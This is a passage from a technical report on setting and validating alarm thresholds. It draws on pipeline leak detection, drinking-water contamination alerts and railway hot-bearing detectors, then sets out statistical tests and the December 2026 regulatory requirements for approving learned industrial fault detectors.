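US regulators did not choose Enbridge's threshold. Federal rules require a company to have a means of detecting leaks and to evaluate it against factors such as the length of the line, its leak history and its distance from sensitive areas. Leak detection software must also follow the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 1130. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) quotes that document's advice on false alarms. Too many alarms make the system less credible and can make operators complacent, so companies should review past alarms when the number becomes excessive. Staff should still evaluate each new alarm separately and not assume that it has the same cause as the last one.

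On 25 July 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B pipeline broke open near Marshall, Michigan, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The leak-detection software raised an alarm within about five minutes, but the control room in Edmonton took 17 hours to recognise the leak.

| Time | Signal | What the control room did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 pm | Pressure alarms as the Marshall pump station trips | The operator attributes them to the planned shutdown |
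| 6:03 pm | Five-minute leak alarm | An analyst blames column separation, and the alarm clears because the oil has stopped moving |
| 4:12 am | Leak alarm eight minutes after a restart | A second analyst gives the same explanation, and pumping goes on until 5:03 |
| 7:36 am | More leak alarms during a second restart | Pumping goes on until 7:52 |
| 11:17 am | A gas-company worker phones to report oil in a creek | Staff close the valves within a minute |

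Column separation is a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe falls too low. In the software's output it looks much like missing oil, and operators usually respond by pumping harder. In this case, pumping harder during the two restarts pushed about 683,000 gallons through the break, 81% of the total spill. By October 2011, the estimated clean-up cost had reached $767 million.

Enbridge's rules should have prevented the restarts. The company listed signs of a leak, and any three required an immediate shutdown and an emergency call to field staff. Three appeared in the first five minutes: the sudden pressure drop, the pump station shutting itself down and the leak alarm. A separate rule required operators to stop pumping if they could not explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes. Enbridge adopted it after a 1991 spill of 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota, in which staff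 also mistook a rupture for column separation. An operator told investigators that staff had grown used to exceeding the ten minutes, and on the night of the later spill a shift lead followed an unapproved draft procedure that allowed longer.

The main problem with the leak alarms was how rarely they were real, rather than how many there were. In 2010, the control room called its leak analysts between 1.6 and 4.2 times per 12-hour shift, or three to eight times a day. That is far fewer than the 144 alarms a day that one operator can handle, although the operators had other alarms to deal with too. One analyst attributed three out of every five calls to column separation. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, estimated that 99 of every 100 leak alarms on pipelines are false.

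If Kuprewicz is right, calling every alarm false would be correct 99% of the time but would still be a bad policy. If the one real leak cost $767 million, as Marshall did, a company could spend up to about $7.7 million checking each of the 99 false alarms and still break even. Most leaks cost far less than Marshall, so the break-even figure is usually much lower. But on the first evening at Marshall, the line was already shut and due to stay shut for ten hours, so sending someone to look would have cost very little.

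The staff also judged the alarm by how common column separation was across Enbridge's network, but Line 6B had recorded only three such alarms in the preceding year, none of them near Marshall. Vapour pockets usually form on high ground, and the ground near Marshall is nearly flat. The NTSB found that operators checked neither the elevation profile nor the alarm history before accepting the analysts' explanation. They also treated the lack of phone calls from Marshall as evidence that there was no leak, though residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since the previous evening.

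Enbridge's operators trained on simulated leaks every year, but the simulator had no leak-detection alarms, so they learned to recognise leaks from pressure changes alone. Operators, analysts and shift leads never trained together. The leak-detection software was least reliable during start-ups and shutdowns, when its alarms needed the most careful interpretation.

After the accident, the NTSB recommended that Enbridge train its control-room staff as teams twice a year and make leak detection work during start-up, shutdown and column separation. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2014), an advisory bulletin from the federal pipeline regulator, extended much of this advice to all pipeline owners. It also encouraged them to assess, after every release, how their leak detection had performed, which would give them a running count of missed leaks. The bulletin set no maximum for missed leaks or false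 alarms.

### Contamination alerts in drinking water

Water utilities monitor chlorine, conductivity, acidity and organic carbon at stations around their pipe networks. Contamination changes some of these readings, but so does switching a pump or drawing water from a different tank. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested how well five programs could distinguish contamination from these routine changes and published the results in *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013). Sandia National Laboratories developed one of the programs, CANARY, with the EPA.

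Four utilities supplied a year of recordings from six stations. The developers used the first three months to configure their programs, and the EPA kept the rest for testing, 1,568 days in all. The EPA's researchers found 13 real episodes of unusual water in the test data. They added 576 simulated contaminations by changing the recorded readings as each contaminant was known to change them. The simulations for each station combined six contaminants, two concentrations, two shapes of rise and fall, and four starting times. The researchers counted alerts less than 30 minutes apart as one.

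| Program | Stations tested | Invalid alerts per station per week | Simulated events detected | Real events detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 6 | 6.5 | 70% | 4 of 13 |
| OptiEDS | 6 | 8.3 | 70% | 8 of 13 |
| ana::tool | 4 | 0.8 | 45% | 1 of 12 |
| BlueBox | 3 | 2.4 | 82% | 2 of 9 |
| Event Monitor | 3 | 16.9 | 78% | 1 of 4 |

The programs ran on different stations, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show how widely alert rates vary when developers have no set limit. The developers had to detect as many events as possible with as few invalid alerts as possible, and their settings produced between one alert every eight or nine days and more than two a day.

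The number of invalid alerts also depended on the station. Station F, where the chemistry of the water changed abruptly, produced 66% of all invalid alerts even though only three of the programs analysed it. CANARY averaged 3.6 invalid alerts a day there and about one every four days elsewhere. Some utilities told the EPA that their staff became desensitised to stations that alerted too often. The EPA suggests considering how stable the water is before choosing a site.

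Across the five programs, the detection rate was 63% for simulated events and 31% for real ones. Part of the gap could be due to chance, because there were only 13 real episodes, or to the real episodes being shorter on average. The EPA's criteria for a real episode were also strict, so some of the alerts it counted as invalid may have been useful to a utility. Even so, a detector that stays within its limit on missed faults when tested only on simulated faults may exceed that limit on real ones.

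Detection also depended on when an injected fault began. At station D, ana::tool detected every fault that began at one of the four starting times, and CANARY detected none of them. At another starting time, with the same settings, CANARY detected 96% and ana::tool 13%. An engineer who tested only one starting time could therefore have found either program better.

To show how a utility might choose a threshold, the EPA plotted the share of events detected against invalid alerts per week, leaving out anything above 3.5 a week as of no practical interest. At one threshold, ana::tool at station D detected 42% of events with 0.97 invalid alerts a week. At the next lower threshold, it detected 53% with 1.1 a week, a gain of 11 percentage points for one extra invalid alert every 54 days. Lowering the threshold again gained only 5 points and added an invalid alert every 13 days. A utility would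 probably choose the second threshold, unless it had already promised its staff no more than one invalid alert a week, in which case it would have to decide whether the 11 points justified renegotiating that limit.

Moving the threshold hardly changed how many events CANARY detected. Its score stays near zero and then jumps almost to one, so few events score in between. At station G, going from the lowest threshold on the plot to the highest cut invalid alerts from 200 to 84 and detected events from 85 to 83. CANARY's developers had sensibly chosen high thresholds, so any further cut in alerts would have to come from other settings, such as how many abnormal readings in a row the program needs before it raises an alert.

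EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) covers the Cincinnati water utility's live use of CANARY at 15 stations from January 2008 to June 2010. Alerts fell from 154 in the first month to 19 in the last as staff improved the sensors and the software's settings. Rerunning the last six months of data with the final settings gave an average of 15 alerts a month. This was much more than the planners had expected, but the utility found it sustainable because staff needed less than 15 minutes on average to investigate an alert, or less than four hours a month in total.

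Reviewers identified 49 real incidents of unusual water quality during the pilot, and CANARY detected 69% of them. Those detections made up 5% of all alerts. Staff nevertheless completed the investigation procedure for 97% of alerts by the end of the pilot, and said the work taught them about their network.

The pilot had no actual contamination, so the EPA simulated 2,015 attacks on a computer model of the city's pipes. In 737 of them, enough contaminant reached a monitoring station for CANARY to be able to detect it. CANARY detected 87% of these, or 32% of all the simulated attacks. The EPA points out that most of the undetectable attacks stayed in isolated parts of the network and did limited harm. Despite the 87% overall rate, CANARY missed every detectable attack involving one particular toxic chemical.

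When CANARY detected an attack, the median time from injection to alert was 10.8 hours. Most of that was the time the contaminated water took to reach a monitoring station, after which CANARY typically took 46 minutes to raise an alert. A lower threshold could shorten only those 46 minutes, so a utility that needed faster warning would have to install more stations.

The monitoring system was also unavailable for 18% of the pilot, nearly all of it because the detection software was down or switched off for maintenance. Contamination during those hours would have raised no alert at any threshold. An agreed limit on missed faults should include this downtime, because people keep drinking the water during it.

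The EPA advises utilities to check the limits offline first, adjust the settings until the alerts are acceptable, and only then ask staff to respond. Utilities should review the alerts regularly afterwards, especially when they change how they run the network. They can repeat the injection test on their own recordings with the EPA's *Event Detection System Deployment, Integration, and Evaluation System (EDDIES)* software.

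### Hot bearings on the railway

A failing wheel bearing heats up, and if nobody stops the train the axle can break. American railways therefore place detectors beside the track that measure each bearing's temperature as the train passes and compare it with the air temperature. According to Roll Call (2024), the government does not require these detectors, and the companies' alarm thresholds vary.

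On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train passed three of them on its way to East Palestine, Ohio. WHYY's *Here’s the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment* gives the readings for the bearing that failed:

| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above the air | Alarm to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 38 °F (21 °C) | No |
| Second, at Salem | 11 miles | 103 °F (57 °C) | No |
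| Third, at East Palestine | 19 miles | 253 °F (141 °C) | Yes |

The engineer of the Norfolk Southern train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, began to stop it as soon as the third detector sounded, but it was too late. The wheel bearing was already about to make its axle fail, according to the NTSB's June 2024 news release, *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*. Thirty-eight cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials.

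The NTSB named three causes for the late warning: the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, Norfolk Southern's operating procedures and the distance between detectors. Fortune (2024) reports that surveillance video showed a fire under the car as it passed Salem, yet the detector there did not get an accurate temperature. The burning bearing read 103 °F above the air temperature, which was below the alarm level. In the terms used earlier, the fault had a low anomaly score because of a measurement error, which a threshold cannot correct.

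The distance between detectors sets a minimum detection delay. At 45 miles an hour, a train takes about 25 minutes to cover 19 miles, and nothing measures its bearings in that time. The detection-delay formula for plant alarms applies here too. If a bearing can go from below the alarm level to failure before the train reaches the next detector and stops, no threshold at that detector will be low enough to prevent the failure.

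A crew alarm set below 103 °F would have stopped this train at Salem. It would presumably also stop many trains with sound bearings, and the cost of those stops may be why the level was higher. Comparing readings from successive detectors would be a cheaper way to get evidence of a failing bearing. The bearing had gained 65 °F in the 11 miles before Salem, about 6 °F a mile, and a rule based on single readings ignores that rise. The comparison also depends on accurate readings, but even the flawed one at Salem showed a clear rise.

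Norfolk Southern did have a second, lower alert level, and the Salem reading sent a non-critical alert to an off-site desk that monitored the detectors. This resembles the two thresholds suggested earlier for a plant, but a worn pump can usually wait until morning, while this bearing left less than half an hour to respond. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, concluded that the company's procedures and inadequate staffing for passing detector information to train crews may have contributed to the accident.

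Its report appeared in July 2024. According to Progressive Railroading, the FRA did not then regulate where railways put the detectors or how they installed, ran and maintained them, unless a detector was connected to the signalling system. The agency said it would use its existing powers on the subject aggressively. A few weeks earlier, the NTSB had asked it to set standards for the detectors and rules on how railways must respond to bearing warnings. NTSB recommendations are not binding, and the board was still tracking the responses in February 2025, when it compiled its *Recommendation Report* (2025).

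### How the four compare

None of the four sectors derived its thresholds from an agreed number of false alarms. The nuclear industry came closest to a formal limit, but that limit was on how much drift a safety system could tolerate. Water utilities came closest to an alarm budget. After two years of tuning, Cincinnati's staff found they could sustain 15 alerts a month. Pipeline and railway companies each chose their own thresholds, and the official response to both accidents dealt more with how people should react to an alarm than with how many false alarms they should have to expect.

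The share of alarms that were real doesn't explain which systems people trusted. It was perhaps 35% for the nuclear transmitters, 5% for Cincinnati's water alerts and, by Kuprewicz's estimate, 1% for pipeline leaks. By the rules of thumb quoted earlier, operators stop responding once a quarter or a half of alarms are false, so they should have stopped responding to all three systems. Yet Cincinnati's staff investigated nearly every alert, and the nuclear technicians calibrated whatever the software flagged.

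The quality of the check probably matters more. A nuclear technician tests a flagged transmitter against a separate instrument. In Cincinnati, staff who couldn't explain an alert from the readings could send someone to inspect the station and take a water sample. At Enbridge, the check was a phone call to an analyst who looked at the same software that had raised the alarm, and who already believed it was unreliable when vapour was present. Nobody inspected the pipe, so each wrong conclusion made the next one easier to believe.

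The sectors also differed in whether anyone looked for faults when no alarm had sounded. At Sizewell B, technicians calibrated transmitters that monitoring had passed as healthy and found the 0.5% it had missed. In Cincinnati, reviewers searched the recordings for unusual water and found about 15 incidents that had raised no alert. Both checks took regular staff time and let engineers measure the rate of missed faults. Enbridge's yearly simulator sessions tested whether operators could spot a pressure drop, but not whether the control room would act on a leak alarm.

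## What must be shown before a learned detector goes live, and afterwards?

Staff at Sizewell B and in Cincinnati could measure how many faults their systems missed because they looked for faults when no alarm had sounded. A plant can plan the same kind of check before it installs a learned detector. Official guidance on AI in industrial plants describes many of the approval steps but mostly leaves the numbers to the site, so the engineers have to work out how much testing is enough.

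### A claim that a test could refute

The approval starts with a written claim about one detector. For the reactor in the earlier example, which must not exceed 110 °C, the claim might be:

- Version 3 of the detector, with its current scoring rule and threshold, reads 14 named sensors every 30 seconds.
- It raises at most one false alarm a week, counting each time the alarm sounds on the console.
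- When a cooling fault makes the temperature rise by 0.5 °C a minute, it sounds within 35 minutes in at least 90% of cases.
- Both limits hold at full load and part load. During start-up and shutdown, the operators rely on the fixed alarms.

An F1 of 0.97 on validation data would be a poor claim, because nobody can compute F1 in service without knowing every fault the detector missed. The version number matters because refitting a scoring rule can change the scores, as it did for GDN on the HAI recordings. In technical report TR 5469 on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC (2024) also expects developers to define the conditions of use as precisely as possible. They can specify a range of inputs or a profile of real use, then check that the test data cover it.

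### Three weeks without a false alarm

The engineer trains on the oldest data, calibrates on later data and tests on the most recent, so that the test includes any drift.

The false-alarm limit determines how long the test must run. If false alarms arrive independently at a steady rate of $r$ a week, the chance of seeing none in $T$ weeks is $e^{-rT}$, which falls to 5% when $rT$ reaches 3.0. Three weeks without a false alarm therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one a week.

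A good detector can fail this test by chance. The table lists longer tests that allow one or two false alarms with the same 95% confidence.

| False alarms allowed | Length of test | Chance of passing at a true rate of one in 4 weeks | Chance of passing at one in 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 weeks | 47% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 weeks | 67% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 weeks | 79% | 97% |

The site has to choose a row before the test begins. If it extends the test each time a false alarm spoils the result, the 95% no longer holds.

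The first such test can use recorded data, but a silent trial on the live plant should follow. In a silent trial, the detector reads live data and writes its alarms to a log instead of the console. This exposes problems that don't show up in a clean recording, such as delayed readings, lost connections and software crashes. It would also measure downtime, which in Cincinnati made the monitoring system unavailable for 18% of the pilot.

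Someone has to investigate each logged alarm within a day or so, while it is still possible to tell whether it was real. Operators can't see the alarms, so they respond to faults as they would have without the detector. If they find a fault during the trial, the log records whether the detector had flagged it, and when.

A three-week trial may include little or no time in some operating regimes. If the plant spends a tenth of its time at part load, the trial contains about two days of it. Two days without a false alarm show only that the detector raises fewer than about ten per week of part-load operation, whereas the claimed limit is one. Evidence for start-ups takes even longer to collect. Ten start-ups without a false alarm show that the chance of one is below 26% per start-up, and a plant that starts up once a month needs ten months to collect them. This is why the example claim excludes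 start-up.

Sites with many detectors collect evidence faster. Fifty detectors at exactly one false alarm a week each would produce about 150 in three weeks, so a total below about 130 shows that their average is within the limit. A good average can still include a few bad detectors, so the engineer should check the worst ones separately.

### Twenty-nine injected faults

The silent trial gives little evidence about missed faults, because a plant may have no real fault in three weeks. The engineer therefore creates some to test the detector. Catching 29 of 29 independent faults shows a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, since a detector that catches only 90% of faults would catch all 29 just 4.7% of the time ($0.9^{29} = 0.047$).

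This test also fails many good detectors, and again the remedy is a larger test that tolerates a miss or two.

| Injected faults | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the detector catches 95% | Chance of passing if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 98% |

A detector must catch well over 90% of faults to have a reasonable chance of passing a test designed to show that it catches at least 90%. Allowing a second attempt with 29 new injected faults after a failed test raises the overall chance of approving a detector that catches only 90% from 4.7% to 9.2%.

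The arithmetic is valid only if the faults are independent. If an engineer adds the same fault to the same hour of recorded data 29 times, the detector gives the same result 29 times. The faults should differ in size, starting time and operating regime. In the EPA's tests at water stations, the starting time alone could determine whether a program detected simulated contamination.

Mixing fault types in one test of 29 proves something only about the mixture. A detector that catches 95% might always miss one type that makes up a twentieth of the test, and it would still pass 23% of the time. If that type is the dangerous one, it deserves its own 29 injections. ISO/IEC recommends starting from the site's hazard analysis. For each hazard, the developers check that:

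- the test data include the hazard at all;
- they cover the reasonable variations of it;
- there are enough varied cases;
- small changes to the input don't change the result.

An engineer can inject a fault by altering recorded readings, running a simulator or disturbing the plant itself. Altering recordings is the easiest, but it leaves out the control system's response, which hid part of each fault in the Munich distillation plant. If an engineer adds a slow drop to a recorded temperature, no controller pushes it back up, so the fault is easier to detect than it would be in a running plant.

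A simulator can include the controller. ISO/IEC points out that a simulator also provides exact labels and lets engineers test combinations of faults that nobody could test on real equipment. But the engineer then needs a smaller number of physical tests to check that the simulator matches the plant. For the reactor, technicians might partly close a cooling valve five times under supervision and compare the recorded scores with the simulated ones.

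The detector must also catch injected faults within the deadline stated in the claim. If operators need an alarm within 35 minutes, one raised after 40 minutes counts as a miss.

### A fallback that works without the detector

The plant's fixed limit alarms and automatic shutdown system should keep their own sensors and settings, and continue to work when the detector's server is down. The site can check this during the silent trial by switching the detector off. If engineers relax a fixed alarm because the detector gives earlier warning, the plant comes to depend on the detector without anyone having approved it for that role.

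An example scheme from ISO/IEC grades AI by its effect on safety. Levels A and B cover AI used in a safety system or in developing one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the shutdown system has to act. At level D, the AI is kept separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. A detector that prompts operators to act early but is given no risk-reduction credit fits level C.

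The site should also decide in advance when it will stop relying on the detector. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when an AI system's output is no longer good enough, but leaves the choice of thresholds to the owner.

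For the example claim, four false alarms in one week would be a sensible trigger for moving the detector's alarms from the console back to the log while an engineer looks for the cause. The fixed alarms would stay on the console. A detector that averages one false alarm a week would reach four by chance only about once a year.

### What a pass leaves open

The tests cover only the operating regimes the plant has visited and the faults someone thought of. An engineer can use the plant's own fault records to estimate how likely an unforeseen fault is, using the Good-Turing method. The chance that the next fault is of a type never recorded before is roughly the number of types recorded exactly once, divided by the total number of recorded faults. If a plant has recorded 20 faults and six types occurred only once, the chance is about 30%.

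Suppose the injected faults cover all the recorded types and the detector catches 90% of them. It will then catch between 63% of all future faults, if it misses every new type, and 93%, if it catches them all. Repeating the experiment with one known type left out of tuning, as with the floor tiles, gives some idea of where in that range the detection rate will fall.

The tests also don't cover how operators respond to alarms. At Marshall, the leak alarm worked, but the control room dismissed it. A site can test the response by injecting a few alarms at the console during a drill, with the shift supervisor's knowledge, and timing what the operators do.

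### When the plant or the model changes

An approval applies to one version of the detector on one configuration of the plant. A replaced sensor, a new feedstock, a retuned controller or a new operating regime can invalidate it. So can a retrained model, a refitted scoring rule or a different sampling interval. ISO/IEC gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which shifts the data even though the new sensor works perfectly.

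Small changes need only a partial review. After replacing a sensor, the engineer can compare a few days of scores from normal operation with those from before the change and rerun the injected faults. A retrained model gives every sample a new score, so it needs the full review.

That limits how often a site can retrain. If a site retrains every month and allows one false alarm a week, each new model spends three of the month's 4.3 weeks in a silent trial and little more than a week in service before the next one arrives. The site can avoid a gap by keeping the approved model on the console while the new one runs silently. But if the limit is one false alarm a month, the trial takes three months, so no model finishes its trial before the next one arrives.

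CISA encourages owners to keep updating models with new plant data to reduce both false alarms and missed faults. ISO/IEC's example scheme is stricter and lets a system keep learning in service only at level D, where it can't affect a safety function. At every other level, learning has to take place offline, during development. Owners can follow both if engineers retrain offline and put each update through approval. Outside level D, a detector that changes its own weights in service would not fit the ISO/IEC scheme, even with the guards on adaptation described earlier.

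### Checks after go-live, and the labels they need

No single check covers everything that can go wrong in service. The checks differ mainly in what someone has to find out before the results can be interpreted.

| Check | Information it needs | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per week, by regime | The cause of each alarm | Normal scores have risen | Lost sensitivity |
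| Distribution of scores, by regime | The operating regime, but no fault labels | Scores have risen or fallen | Milder or new kinds of fault |
| Repeated fault injection | The time and type of each injected fault | Lost sensitivity to those faults | Faults nobody has injected |
| Search for faults that raised no alarm | Inspections and maintenance records | Real missed faults | Faults that the inspections also miss |

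The number of alarms, though the easiest measure to track, is also the easiest to misread, because a falling count can mean that the detector has lost sensitivity.

Such a loss shows up sooner in the score distribution. An engineer can count the samples that pass the second, looser threshold suggested earlier, which raises no alarm. In the running example, about 29 normal samples a day should pass a threshold of 2.33. If all scores fall by half a unit, only about seven do, so the count needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Because neighbouring samples are correlated, the daily count varies more than it would for independent ones, but a fall of that size should be clear within days.

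The engineer should keep a separate count for each operating regime, because if the plant moves from mostly full load to mostly part load, the overall distribution changes even though the detector behaves as before in each regime.

Fault injection has to continue because it is the only one of these checks that measures detection on demand. At one injection a week, repeating the 29-fault demonstration takes about seven months. By then the detector could have been insensitive for a long time, so the engineer needs a way to evaluate results as they arrive.

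### Betting against the detector

Wald's sequential test can do this for a fault of known size with independent samples. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, developed a version that makes no assumption about how the data change. The engineer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, after each decision, that the detector is breaking its error limit $\varepsilon$. After $t$ decisions the stake is

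$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(z_i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if decision $i$ was wrong and 0 if it was right, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If the detector keeps to its limit, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the stake isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$, however long the monitoring lasts. With $\delta$ at 5%, the engineer acts when the stake reaches 20.

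For the weekly injected faults, with a limit of 10% missed, a bet of $\lambda = 2.22$ is best for detecting a rise to 30%. Each missed fault multiplies the stake by 3, and each caught fault multiplies it by 0.78. Three misses in a row from the start raise the stake to 27, above the required 20. If the missed-fault rate has risen to 30%, the stake reaches 20 after a little over 20 injections on average, or about five months. If the rate has risen to 50%, it takes about eight weeks.

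After a long period with few misses, the test is slower to detect a rise in the miss rate. Twenty catches in a row shrink the stake to 0.007, and a later rise to 30% would then take about 55 injections to detect. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by cutting the bet to zero while the errors so far average below the limit. They also suggest using only recent results, which reacts faster but makes a false signal more likely. An engineer could instead reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. That turns the test into a CUSUM, but the false-signal guarantee no longer covers the whole monitoring period.

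The same test can detect a breach of the false-alarm limit much more quickly. At one false alarm a week, about 13% of days have at least one. If the rate rises to one a day, a suitable bet reaches 20 in five or six days. The test should use one result per day, not one per sample, because its guarantee requires the chance of an error to stay within the limit at every step, given everything that has happened so far. Just after a false alarm, the next sample is much more likely to cause another, so a detector that keeps to its weekly limit could still fail a test on individual samples.

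In their main outlier-detection test, Timans and colleagues monitored a total error rate that combined false alarms and misses. This would be a mistake in a plant, because if one sample in 1,000 is faulty, a detector that never sounds has a total error rate of only 0.1%. The engineer should run separate tests for the false-alarm limit and the missed-fault limit.

The method requires a label after each decision showing whether it was right, and Timans and colleagues leave versions without labels to future work. Testing for false alarms takes little labeling, because a day without an alarm can't contain a false one, so somebody has to label only the alarms. On an ordinary day without an alarm, nobody knows whether a fault was missed, so the test for missed faults has to rely on injected faults or inspections.

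Timans and colleagues tested the method on photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the outliers and a limit of 10% on both the error rate and the chance of a false signal. As the share of outliers grew, a simple running average of the errors followed the true error rate closely but raised many false signals. The betting test kept its guarantee and responded faster than the other methods that kept theirs. The results were similar when they monitored the prediction intervals of a model of a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. Neither experiment involved alarms in a plant. The guarantee also covers only one threshold at a time, so it no longer holds if an engineer monitors several and keeps switching to the one that looks best.

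### What official texts require in December 2026

CISA and other agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. It advises owners to test first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. Under the guidance, owners should also know what false positives and false negatives to expect, compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives, log the system's inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass it.

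The guidance sets no numerical limit on false alarms or missed faults. In its fictional example of a generator, the company wants warning of failures 30 days ahead, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and allows the system at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. The company requires only that false alarms be "rare" and give the operator enough context to act.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, describes how to choose the size of a test but sets no requirements. Engineers derive the tolerable failure rate from the hazard analysis, choose a confidence level, such as 95%, and calculate the number of test cases from the two. The 29-fault test follows the same logic. TR 5469 also notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid its use.

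ISO/IEC is preparing a more demanding successor, the multi-part technical specification TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for using AI inside a safety function and for protecting AI systems with conventional safety functions. Engineers are to use it together with existing functional-safety standards. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

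The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The stated reasons include delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

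From those dates, providers will have to test against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance. The system must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, and the instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. The company using the system must monitor it as the instructions describe, and the provider must collect performance data for as long as the system is in service. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template.

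The Act sets no accuracy figure, so a provider might satisfy its wording by declaring an F1 score on a public benchmark. A buyer should instead ask for the false-alarm and missed-fault rates, and for the operating regimes and faults used to measure them.

Many industrial detectors will fall outside these duties. The critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it doesn't include those in an ordinary chemical plant. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that not every AI system in the listed sectors is high-risk. Under the new definition, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A detector that warns a water utility of contamination probably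 qualifies, but one that only helps to schedule pump maintenance probably doesn't, unless its failure could endanger someone.

Systems on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new duties as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Owners of learned detectors would be wise to settle with the provider, before 2027 ends, whether retraining on new plant data counts as a significant change.

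Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have also kept to general principles. Their joint paper of September 2024 on AI in nuclear applications bases the care required on the consequences of a failure and the system's degree of autonomy, but gives no error rates. The NRC's acceptance of online monitoring for pressure transmitters, described earlier, remains a more specific precedent, although that method compares redundant sensors and doesn't learn.
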